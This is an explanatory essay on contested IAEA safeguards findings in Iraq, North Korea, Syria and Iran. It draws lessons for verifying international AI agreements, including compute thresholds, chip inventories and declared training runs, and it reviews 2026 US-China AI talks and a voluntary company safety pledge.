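# What contested nuclear safeguards findings teach about verifying international AI agreements

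## What safeguards do and what an AI agreement would need to verify

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental body in Vienna that checks whether states keep their nuclear material out of weapons. Its measures, called safeguards, consist of compulsory reports from states, inspections, samples, seals, cameras, and analysis of the results. Several states have rejected the inspectors' findings, and these disputes are now also relevant to agreements limiting advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A government that joined such an agreement would want to know whether the other signatories were complying, and governments have the most experience with such checks in the nuclear field. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than 50 years of international nuclear monitoring and over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification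 requirements, compared with two major ones in all other arms control and non-proliferation since the Second World War.

Doubts about nuclear safeguards date back to the first proposals for them. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for enforceable safeguards on atomic energy but did not propose how to check compliance (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*). Four months later, a board of American consultants warned in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report that inspection would not be adequate if national governments were otherwise free to exploit atomic energy. Governments later settled for something close to that arrangement. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, leaves national nuclear industries in place and requires every member without nuclear weapons to put its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards.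 By Baker's count, treaties of this kind prohibit all but ten states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

### From a declaration to the Security Council

Suppose a state has a single plant that makes uranium fuel for power reactors. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard kind for states without nuclear weapons, puts all its nuclear material under safeguards and requires it to declare how much it has and where. The state also provides the plant's design, so that inspectors know where uranium enters, where it could leave, and where a camera would be useful. It then reports what comes in, what goes out, and what the plant holds at each stocktaking.

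Inspectors visit the plant and compare these reports with its books. They count containers, weigh some of them, take radiation readings to see whether the contents match the label, and send small samples to a laboratory. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras. A broken seal shows that somebody has been inside a container, though a seal will not keep a determined person out. Mayhew and colleagues note that the model text for comprehensive agreements, which the IAEA published in 1972, explicitly provides for such devices.

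The Agency's secretariat does the evaluation in Vienna. Books and measurements never agree to the gram, because every instrument has some error and uranium collects in pipes and filters, so the analysts check whether a gap is larger than those causes can explain. They also look at satellite images, trade data and any information from other governments. If something does not fit, the secretariat asks the state about it, and a corrected entry or a new measurement may settle the matter. If nothing settles it, the secretariat has a finding, which is a conclusion about the state that the inspecting body reports and which carries no penalty. Examples include an unexplained discrepancy, a uranium particle of a kind the plant does not make, or a building missing from the declaration.

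The decision then passes from inspectors to governments. The Director General, who heads the secretariat, reports to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 states. Only the Board can formally find a state in non-compliance, meaning that the state has breached its safeguards agreement. This takes a majority of the members voting, as in the vote against Iran in June 2025. Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to the Agency's members, the United Nations Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board has used its own judgement about when to report to the Security Council, although the Statute's wording makes the report sound automatic.

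The model agreement also lets the Board go to the Security Council if the Agency cannot verify that *no* diversion has taken place. This makes a considerable difference when a state keeps inspectors out, because nobody then has to prove that the state built or hid anything.

The Security Council then decides how to respond. It can impose sanctions, issue demands, or do nothing if one of its five permanent members uses its veto. The IAEA itself can do little more than withdraw technical assistance and suspend a member's privileges. Our imaginary state will probably never reach this stage, because the secretariat will draw a favourable conclusion about it each year.

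### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything it should. Inspectors can test correctness by measuring what is in front of them, but completeness also depends on what exists elsewhere in the country. Our state could account for every kilogram at its fuel plant, pass each inspection honestly, and still be enriching uranium in a tunnel two hundred kilometres away.

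A comprehensive agreement legally covers that tunnel, because it applies to all the state's nuclear material, declared or not. The agreement's routine tools, however, work at declared places. Baker finds that this system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In every such case the weapons programme was exposed or ended before it produced a weapon, but Iraq came close, which persuaded governments to strengthen the rules.

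Their main remedy was the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts a Protocol agrees to tell the IAEA about more of its nuclear activity, including buildings next to its nuclear plants and the manufacture of certain equipment, and to let inspectors into more places at short notice. Under a comprehensive agreement alone, inspectors can also ask to see a suspect site, but the request amounts to an open challenge and the IAEA has hardly ever made one. Baker describes asking for access as much easier politically under a Protocol. Protocols are voluntary, and some states have declined to sign one.

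For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the strongest annual conclusion the IAEA draws is that *declared* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. It extends that conclusion to *all* nuclear material only if the state also has a Protocol in force, and only after a long evaluation.

Baker reports no known major failure of the stronger system, in which both agreements apply. That is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. There have been at most a few known attempts to cheat against the strongest nuclear verification systems, and the count would miss any programme that stayed hidden. It also rests mainly on reports by the IAEA and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Inspectors looking for undeclared sites rely on their own limited information and on tips that national intelligence agencies choose to give them, and an accused state will often regard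 those agencies as its enemies.

### Compute, training runs and models

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers, called model weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly as it processes text, images or other data. This process is called a training run. For the most capable models, it takes many thousands of specialised chips weeks or months and produces a file that anyone with access can copy. Compute is the processing capacity involved, measured in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP).

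An agreement covering every training run would apply even to students' homework, so proposals usually include a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which the duties apply. Domestic law already uses such thresholds. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that rate in practice, it does roughly 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. Ten thousand such chips would cross the European threshold in about 29 days, and one thousand would cross it in a little under ten months. An inspector who has counted the chips in a building therefore knows what the owner *could* train there in a given time, but not whether the owner did so. The owner may have used the chips that month to answer customers' queries with a model finished last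 year.

Thresholds also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. A threshold that covers every dangerous model today will miss some later unless it is changed. Baker makes this point and suggests updating the threshold as algorithms improve.

One of Baker's sample rules is that developers must stop training a large model once its ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a set level on an objective test. If two rival governments adopted this rule, each would want to check the other's compute by finding out where its large stocks of chips are, because a hidden stock could be used for a secret training run. Each would also want a list of the other's large training runs, with their size and dates, and some way to compare the list with what the chips actually did. Finally, someone would have to test the models, since the rule depends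 on what a model can do.

The compute check looks most like nuclear safeguards. Advanced chips are physical objects made in a few factories, and an inspector can count them much as the IAEA counts fuel assemblies. Checking declared training runs brings back the problem of the tunnel, because a developer can describe one run accurately and leave out another. The models themselves have no good nuclear counterpart. Removing uranium from a plant creates a shortfall that will eventually show up in the accounts, but copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place.

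Baker is fairly hopeful about hardware-based checks, and thinks the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than ones nuclear arms control overcame if two conditions are met. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets, and governments would have to start early with a limited system they can expand. Both conditions are demanding. Baker also thought in 2023 that states would accept less cost and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a low priority. AI security has since become a subject of presidential summits.

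### The position in early December 2026

None of the arrangements the United States and China announced in autumn 2026 includes a published provision for international verification, and neither does the pledge American AI companies made at the White House.

The US and China held a first exchange on AI in September under their existing trade consultation mechanism, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after President Trump met President Xi, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what either side would have to tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump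 administration's preferred name for AI.) US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later added that the dialogue would cover sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These arrangements could be useful in an emergency, but an incident channel works only if the government that has had the incident chooses to report it, and nobody can check what it leaves out.

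Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on television that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person involved. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported that the written statements from the talks do not contain this understanding. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. The same report raises the question of whether one person could approve a whole operation or a commander would have to confirm each strike. Until the governments answer that, an inspector would not know what to look for. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that they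 have also not explained how the understanding will work in practice.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing. The guardrails seem unlikely to include an inspectorate, since during the same trip he declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as quoted by VOA. By contrast, when asked in September whether the bilateral dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

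The two governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report that covers the plan but not the meeting itself. Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A shared duty of that sort would at least give a verifier a requirement to check.

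The American companies' pledge is more concrete. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point accord with the White House that relies on internal controls and independent audits, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It is voluntary, and it has no penalties, a feature that supplied the headline of PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026). Officials and companies met on 3 December to set dates, with SpaceX now in the list of participants where xAI had been. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, gives the results:

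| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

An outside auditor is a real addition, and if the companies keep to the dates, they will have people inside them whose job is to watch how models behave. But each company hires its own auditor, and its own board reviews the result. Under the announced terms, foreign governments have no role in this, and a Chinese official would have little reason to trust the outcome.

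There are four views on what the nuclear record teaches about closing that gap. Some writers want an inspectorate that counts chips as the IAEA counts uranium, while others want verification methods that need no trusted inspector. Critics reply that the nuclear comparison is misleading, and states that host no leading AI developer have their own objections. The disagreement is about five questions: whether anyone can show that a list of training runs is complete, whether inspectors can examine a model without learning its secrets, whether both sides can trust the monitoring equipment, whether an algorithm's output can support an accusation, and who may make an accusation, on whose evidence, and before whom.

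## Disputed findings in Iraq, North Korea and Syria

### Iraq, 1991

Before the Gulf War, the IAEA had no dispute with Iraq. About twice a year, its inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre outside Baghdad, checked the enriched uranium fuel of two research reactors, and found the declared amounts in place. Iraq's declaration was accurate but incomplete. Iraqi scientists were working on enriching uranium for a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha that Iraq had not declared and the inspectors did not enter.

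Iraq's defeat in the war gave the inspectors new powers. In April 1991 the Security Council made it a condition of the ceasefire that Iraq give up any nuclear weapons work and let the IAEA go anywhere it asked to go. Iraq replied that it had no such work. But dust from its nuclear sites contained traces of uranium that did not fit its declared work. In June an inspection team following an American intelligence tip caught up with a convoy of lorries carrying large electromagnets. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the team managed to photograph the convoy. The magnets came from calutrons, machines that use a magnetic field to separate light uranium atoms from heavy ones. The United States had enriched uranium this way for its first bomb and then dropped the method as wasteful, so hardly anyone had been looking for it.

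Iraq admitted in July that it had been enriching uranium but said the purpose was peaceful. The Board found it in non-compliance the same month. In September inspectors found papers on weapon design in a Baghdad building, and Iraqi guards kept the team in the car park for four days, trying to get the papers back.

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the programme, defected in 1995. Iraq then admitted that after invading Kuwait in 1990 it had started a crash effort to make a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel, which inspectors had been counting. It planned to do this between two inspections, but the war interrupted it. Besides missing Iraq's undeclared buildings, the old system sent inspectors to the declared ones too seldom to stop a government that was prepared to be caught a few months later.

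Governments later fixed much of this, for example through the Additional Protocol. But they could not make the access inspectors had in Iraq in 1991 a normal part of safeguards, because Iraq had accepted it only after losing a war. A government joining an AI agreement voluntarily would be unlikely to offer the same access.

### North Korea, 1992–93

The IAEA's next dispute began within a year, and Time magazine reported that the Agency entered it hoping to avoid a similar embarrassment. North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In its initial declaration that May, North Korea listed a nearly finished plant, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory, at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. The plant was for reprocessing, which means dissolving used reactor fuel and extracting the plutonium formed in it.

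North Korea said it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods from its small experimental reactor. It also told the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, about an experiment in the 1970s that had yielded a few grams, according to a statement by the IAEA (1993). Officials showed inspectors the plutonium from 1990. A history on a United Nations website puts the amount at less than 100 grams, and the figure usually given is about 90. That amount was no threat in itself, because the IAEA's "significant quantity" for plutonium, the approximate amount with which the making of one bomb cannot be excluded, is 8 kilograms.

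The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste, and the samples let them date the work. Plutonium from a reactor is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium and so sets a clock to zero. After *t* years, the number of americium atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241 is roughly

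e^(0.0485 *t*) − 1,

which comes to about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. Plutonium that North Korea had separated in one campaign in 1990 should therefore have looked about two years old in 1992, wherever in the plant the inspectors found it. They found several ages, which pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The plutonium's mixture of isotopes gave a separate check. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of the heavier isotopes its plutonium contains. Extraction always leaves a little plutonium in the waste, and this residue should have the same mixture as the product if both came from the same fuel. In North Korea, the mixtures in the waste and the product did not match.

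The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) found that the plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel. The plutonium and the waste also did not match each other, and neither was consistent with a single reprocessing campaign. There was presumably more plutonium than North Korea had declared. In January 1993, a team of senior officials told North Korea that the missing amount might be "grams or kilograms". The measurements were good enough to discredit the declaration, but they could not show whether North Korea had hidden a small laboratory quantity or most of the plutonium needed for a bomb.

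In a paper that the United Nations (1995) circulated at a conference of the treaty's members, North Korea attributed one inconsistency to a calculation error by the IAEA's secretariat and another to solution from the old plutonium experiment, which it said had gone into the waste tank. The second explanation is possible, because older plutonium in the tank would change what inspectors measured there. But it doesn't explain the mismatch between the plutonium product and the history of the fuel, which is presumably why North Korea also claimed a calculation error. North Korea also complained that Blix had demanded further inspections on 9 February 1993, only a day after the inspectors who were to redo the calculation arrived in Vienna.

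The quantity and composition of the reprocessing waste would show how much fuel had gone through the plant. The IAEA believed that two places at Yongbyon held such waste. In September 1992 North Korea allowed officials to visit one of them briefly, and they saw what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that the building also had an underground floor, which they had not seen. When they asked to return and take samples, North Korea objected that the site was military and that the request relied on information from a third party. The IAEA replied that military sites were not exempt and that its own samples had first raised the doubts.

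That third party was the United States. In a closed session on 22 February 1993, the Board looked at American satellite photographs of the building under construction, taken before earth hid its lower floor. The photographs made the case for a visit much easier to understand than a table of isotope ratios did. They also gave North Korea grounds to say that the inspectors were working for the United States, with which it was formally still at war.

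On 9 February Blix requested a special inspection, a rarely used procedure for access beyond routine inspections. The Board backed him on 25 February and gave North Korea a month to comply. In its reply on 10 March, North Korea cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and a "state of semi-war" at home. Two days later it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 16 March it accused secretariat officials of having "joined in a plot" against it.

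On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2. According to the IAEA report, the breach was North Korea's refusal to give access to information and places that the Board had called essential. The Board added that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, but it did not find that North Korea had hidden plutonium. Letters were enough to establish the refusal, so the Board's members did not have to judge a dispute about radiochemistry.

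The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider and imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, reported that North Korea then claimed to be outside the treaty and holding off only for talks with the United States, while Western lawyers considered it still bound. From then on, inspectors' access depended largely on those talks. In 1994 North Korea blocked some of their work at the Radiochemical Laboratory and later allowed it as "a special exception". The IAEA reported that this exception was tied to progress with Washington. That spring North Korea also unloaded the reactor's fuel without letting inspectors set aside the rods they needed to reconstruct its history. A deal with the United States in October froze the plants and delayed the special inspection for years.

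The inspection never took place. The deal collapsed, North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Nobody outside the country knows how much plutonium it had separated before 1992. An inspector would face a similar problem if an AI developer carried out three training runs and declared only one, but it would be harder to solve because computation leaves no isotopes that the inspector could date.

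### Iraq, 2002–03

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. They had to find out whether Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme, as the United States and Britain alleged and Iraq denied. Much of the case against Iraq rested on two pieces of evidence.

One dispute concerned high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres across, that Iraq had tried to buy abroad. American officials said the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iraq said they were casings for artillery rockets. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the Security Council in February 2003 that Iraq had specified the tubes far more precisely than any rocket required. Some US government specialists, including centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy, did not believe the tubes were for centrifuges.

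Examining the tubes could not settle what they were for, because the same tube might in principle be used in a rocket or a centrifuge. The IAEA therefore traced how Iraq had come to buy them. Its inspectors visited the rocket factory, interviewed the engineers, and collected designs, samples, procurement records and the minutes of the committees that had set the specifications. They could then see why Iraq had tightened the tolerances over the years, which had been the most suspicious feature. Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor as Director General, reported to the Security Council on 7 March that the tubes were unlikely to have been meant for centrifuges and that Iraq would have needed a considerable redesign to use them that way.

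The other evidence was a set of letters and contracts that seemed to record a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. In January, President Bush, citing the British government, had told Congress that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. The IAEA asked for the evidence, and the United States provided copies of the documents in early February. Agency officials quickly discredited them by comparing the letterheads, dates, signatures and legal references with genuine papers from Niger's government and with public information. They found mistakes that Niger's own ministries would not have made. One letter, dated October 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic and that the allegation based on them was unfounded.

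No one prominent defended the documents for long, though a British inquiry in 2004 relied on other intelligence to uphold the more general claim that Iraq had sought African uranium. The broader finding, that inspectors had seen no sign of a revived nuclear programme, met more resistance. On 16 March 2003 Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and argued that the IAEA had a record of missing what Saddam Hussein was doing. The invasion began four days later. The American-led team that searched Iraq afterwards concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

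Cheney's argument had some merit. The IAEA had missed the earlier programme, and a clean report from a body with that history deserves some doubt. But by 2003 the inspectors had powers and methods that they had lacked in the 1980s, and they had given reasons that anyone could check. The American government had seen the evidence but preferred its own assessment. Any inspectorate that depends on powerful members for money, intelligence and enforcement risks having those members disregard its findings, whether it clears a state or accuses one.

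### Syria, 2007–11

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large square building near the Euphrates, at what the IAEA calls Dair Alzour. President Bashar al-Assad told the BBC a few weeks later that it was an unfinished military building and that Syria had no interest in nuclear activity, as al-bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026) recounts. By then Syria was already clearing the remains.

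The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010) says that the agency received information in April 2008 alleging that a building in Syria, by then destroyed, had been a nuclear reactor. Syria had allegedly built it with North Korean help and had not yet begun operating it. The inspectors therefore had to work out what the building had been from photographs that mostly came from governments hostile to Syria. Syria let them visit the site once, in June 2008.

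They took soil and dust samples there and found a significant number of natural uranium particles that had been chemically processed. Syria said the uranium came from the bombs. Some munitions do contain uranium, but it is depleted uranium, which is what remains after enrichment has removed much of the lighter isotope, uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235 and depleted uranium usually 0.2 to 0.3%, a difference that a laboratory can measure in a single particle. The shape and chemistry of the particles did not fit munitions either. Syria supplied no supporting documents and, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor* notes, did not allow the Agency to confirm that the building had been non-nuclear.

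Still, the particles did not prove there had been a reactor, so the IAEA relied on the building's dimensions, its layout and what looked like a pumping station for cooling water on the river. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the IAEA likened the structure to the gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor at Yongbyon. In May 2011, after three years without another visit, the secretariat said the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, called this the Agency's best assessment based on all the information it had, and said Syria had had ample time to cooperate.

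Syria responded within days by promising full cooperation, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Syria, the IAEA's New Best Friend* (2011) greeted with some sarcasm. The Board did not wait to see whether Assad would keep this promise before finding Syria in non-compliance on 9 June and referring the case to the Security Council. Only 17 of the Board's 35 members voted in favour, while six, including Russia and China, voted against and eleven abstained. The Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes, took no action.

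An accused government can still dispute a finding after a vote like this. Syria could point out that half the Board had declined to support the finding, that "very likely" is not "certainly", and that the alleged evidence lay under rubble because another state had bombed the site. But Syria had itself cleared the rubble and kept the inspectors away. The IAEA was right to report a probability and label it as one. If a secretariat must be certain before it reports, a state can protect itself by destroying the evidence quickly enough.

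### What access to Syria has shown

Little happened for more than a decade. Then in 2024, Assad's government allowed the IAEA to take samples at three other locations that the agency suspected had served the reactor, SpaceWar reported. Samples from one location contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Some were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). Assad fell that December. The new government said it had no information that could explain the particles. In June 2025 it promised unrestricted access to the sites under investigation, according to Kroepke's *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites* (2025).

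The largest discovery came from a letter of 17 July 2026, in which Syria told the IAEA about a site it had never declared. Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, visited the site in August. He told reporters that inspectors had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material (Liechtenstein, 2026: *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it as fuel rods. They also saw large quantities of graphite at another location, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026).

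These quantities fit the 2011 judgement very well. A Yongbyon-type reactor uses graphite to slow the neutrons and holds roughly 50 tonnes of natural uranium metal fuel, so Syria appears to have had at least one full load ready. Excavation at Dair Alzour uncovered cooling infrastructure that the IAEA considers consistent with a reactor. Grossi said the reactor had been "almost completed" and was of a kind that produces weapons material very efficiently (Murphy 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). He declined to infer a weapons programme from this and said the old government's intentions "cannot be judged".

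Press accounts of the Agency's confidential report disagree slightly about its wording. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) says the report confirms that the building was a reactor under construction, while Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* uses the older wording, that it was "very likely" a reactor. The difference matters less than it did in 2011, because the report states without qualification that the former authorities failed to declare nuclear material and facilities, including the reactor.

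On 9 September 2026 the Board ended the case by consensus. Its resolution terminated the provisions of the 2011 decision and commended Syria for resolving its non-compliance (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret nuclear*, 2026). The uranium stays in Syria under IAEA surveillance. The British delegate told the Board that her government was still waiting to learn where the material had come from, and urged Syria to accept an Additional Protocol (Farrey, *Syria*, 2026).

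Syria's foreign minister said that the government had opened up on its own initiative, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a secret deal brokered by the United States over a site that Israel had been watching for two years. It also quotes Charles Lister of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, who says the new rulers want to settle inherited problems that could hold back Syria's international rehabilitation. These explanations are compatible. If Lister is right, the 2011 finding was eventually useful because it gave a later government a problem to resolve, but only fifteen years after the vote and once the government that had hidden the uranium was gone.

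### Findings, access and acceptance

Later evidence, where it is available, generally supports the inspectors' technical judgements. They were right about the tubes and the Niger letters, and the uranium and graphite found in Syria strongly support what they said in 2011. The amount of hidden plutonium in North Korea remains unknown, but nobody has produced a convincing innocent explanation for the samples. The serious failure was in Iraq before 1991, where inspectors measured the declared material correctly but had no measurements from anywhere else.

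Most discrepancies never reach the Board, so these four famous disputes are weak evidence of how often states accept a finding. They are better evidence of what happens when a government has decided not to accept one. Measurement can still expose a false declaration, as the americium did at Yongbyon, but it cannot force the state to grant further access. Iraq gave inspectors access in 1991 because it had lost a war, and again in 2002 under the threat of another. Syria did so after its government fell. North Korea, which kept its government and avoided a war, never let inspectors see what was under the floor.

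## The dispute over Iran, 2003 to 2026

Iran, unlike North Korea, has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and until 2025 it let inspectors work at its declared sites. It has also responded to most of the IAEA's findings, so both sides of the argument are on record.

### Enriched particles and imported parts

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors took samples there the following spring and found particles of highly enriched uranium. In June 2003 the IAEA (2003) told Iran that the particles did not fit its declarations. Iran had said it tested its centrifuges only by simulation, without nuclear material.

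Iran replied that the particles had arrived on centrifuge parts it had bought abroad, as the Arms Control Association reported at the time. This was plausible, because a centrifuge that has run in one plant carries traces of that plant's uranium to the next. In August inspectors took samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, and the IAEA found particles of both high-enriched and low-enriched uranium in them. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium, so the claim about simulations was false.

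Iran's claim about imported parts held up better. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that the IAEA had traced the parts to Pakistan and that the contamination appeared to match uranium enriched there. Pakistan later handed over parts of its own for comparison. In September 2005 the IAEA said the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's account of most of the highly enriched particles. Inspectors had also found uranium enriched to 36%, and in early 2006 the IAEA (2006) was still looking for the source of some highly enriched particles and of the low enriched ones.

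The laboratories had measured the particles correctly, but the obvious inference, that Iran had made highly enriched uranium, was probably wrong for most of them. The IAEA was able to discover this because another government had the same equipment and agreed to help.

The Board still had grounds for complaint, since Iran had hidden the tests at Kalaye and much else. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February. The Council told Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it refused.

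### Documents from other governments

In 2005 American officials also showed the IAEA documents that had reportedly left Iran on a laptop. The documents described a uranium conversion project, tests of high explosives, and work on fitting a missile with what looked like a nuclear warhead. Other governments later added material. Iran called the documents forgeries, though it confirmed some details, such as its work on fast detonators, which it said were for civilian and conventional military use. It also complained that the IAEA expected it to respond to documents whose originals it had never seen.

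The IAEA largely conceded this last point in 2008, when it acknowledged that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and was not allowed to give Iran copies. ElBaradei, still Director General, asked the governments concerned to lift the restriction. They had an understandable reason to refuse, since a document can reveal who copied it. But the IAEA had found that the Niger letters were forged by checking their details against genuine papers, and Iran could hardly do the same with documents it had only seen on a screen.

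In November 2011 the IAEA, now under Amano, published a much fuller account. It had compared information from more than ten states with its own inspections, interviews and procurement records, and judged the information credible overall. It concluded that Iran had run a structured programme of work relevant to a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003, and that some of this work might be continuing. Agreement among so many states is strong evidence if they obtained their information independently, but outsiders could not tell to what extent they had.

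Iran reached a deal with the United States and five other powers in July 2015, accepting limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. As part of the deal, the IAEA wrote a final assessment of the old allegations that December. It concluded that Iran had made a coordinated weapons-related effort before the end of 2003, that some activities had continued afterwards, and that none had gone beyond studying feasibility and acquiring certain skills. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009. The Board then closed its consideration of the matter. Iran has since treated the matter as settled, although the assessment contradicted its claim that it had never worked on a weapon.

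### The archive and the undeclared sites

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large archive on Iran's past nuclear work. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented it on television in April, and the United States left the nuclear deal the next month. Iran said the archive was a fake. The IAEA now has all of it, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. (Their account is the most detailed one cited here of what the IAEA concluded, but all three are strong critics of Iran.)

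In 2018 and 2019 the IAEA reviewed all its information on Iran and identified four places to ask about. Iran was then applying the Additional Protocol provisionally, so inspectors could ask to visit them. They went to Turquzabad, a warehouse yard in Tehran, in 2019, and to Varamin and a site they called Marivan in 2020. At all three they found particles of processed uranium (IAEA, 2025). Iran had razed the fourth place, Lavisan-Shian, in 2003 and 2004, too thoroughly for samples to be useful.

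The particles changed the argument about sources because Iran could dismiss a document as forged, but it needed another explanation for uranium in the inspectors' own samples. Between 2020 and 2024 the Board passed five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate. In the last, it asked for a comprehensive assessment, which Grossi delivered on 31 May 2025 as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

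Inspectors had previously treated the sites mostly as separate puzzles. Now the IAEA connected them, in the following way according to Albright and colleagues:

- Scientists at a Tehran laboratory produced about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal in experiments between 1995 and 2000. The IAEA cannot say where some of it went.
- At Lavisan-Shian in 2003, Iran used uranium from this stock to make small neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb.
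- At Marivan it set off four full-scale hemispherical explosive systems of the kind that compresses a bomb's core. It also planned a "cold test", a trial of a complete device without weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA does not know whether this took place.
- Varamin was a pilot plant for uranium conversion. Iran dismantled it around the end of 2003, and equipment from it ended up at Turquzabad, where it stayed until 2018. Nobody outside Iran knows where it is now.

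The IAEA concluded that these places had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Albright and colleagues think weapons work continued after that in a reduced and better hidden form. The Arms Control Association is much keener on negotiating with Iran, but its *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* also found a "clear, compelling case" that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations.

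### Iran's case and the IAEA's reply

Iran answered within three days in a long note, which the IAEA published as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran said that it had declared all its nuclear material and activities, that it had never sought nuclear weapons, and that nobody had shown that any material had been diverted to military use.

The note's main legal argument was that the Board had closed these matters in 2015 and had dealt with Lavisan-Shian as early as 2004. The 2015 resolution did close the Board's consideration of the earlier allegations, but inspectors found the particles four or five years later, and a state must declare its nuclear material even if the Board has stopped discussing an older question. The IAEA described Lavisan-Shian and Marivan as "no longer outstanding", but explained that this did not mean "resolved".

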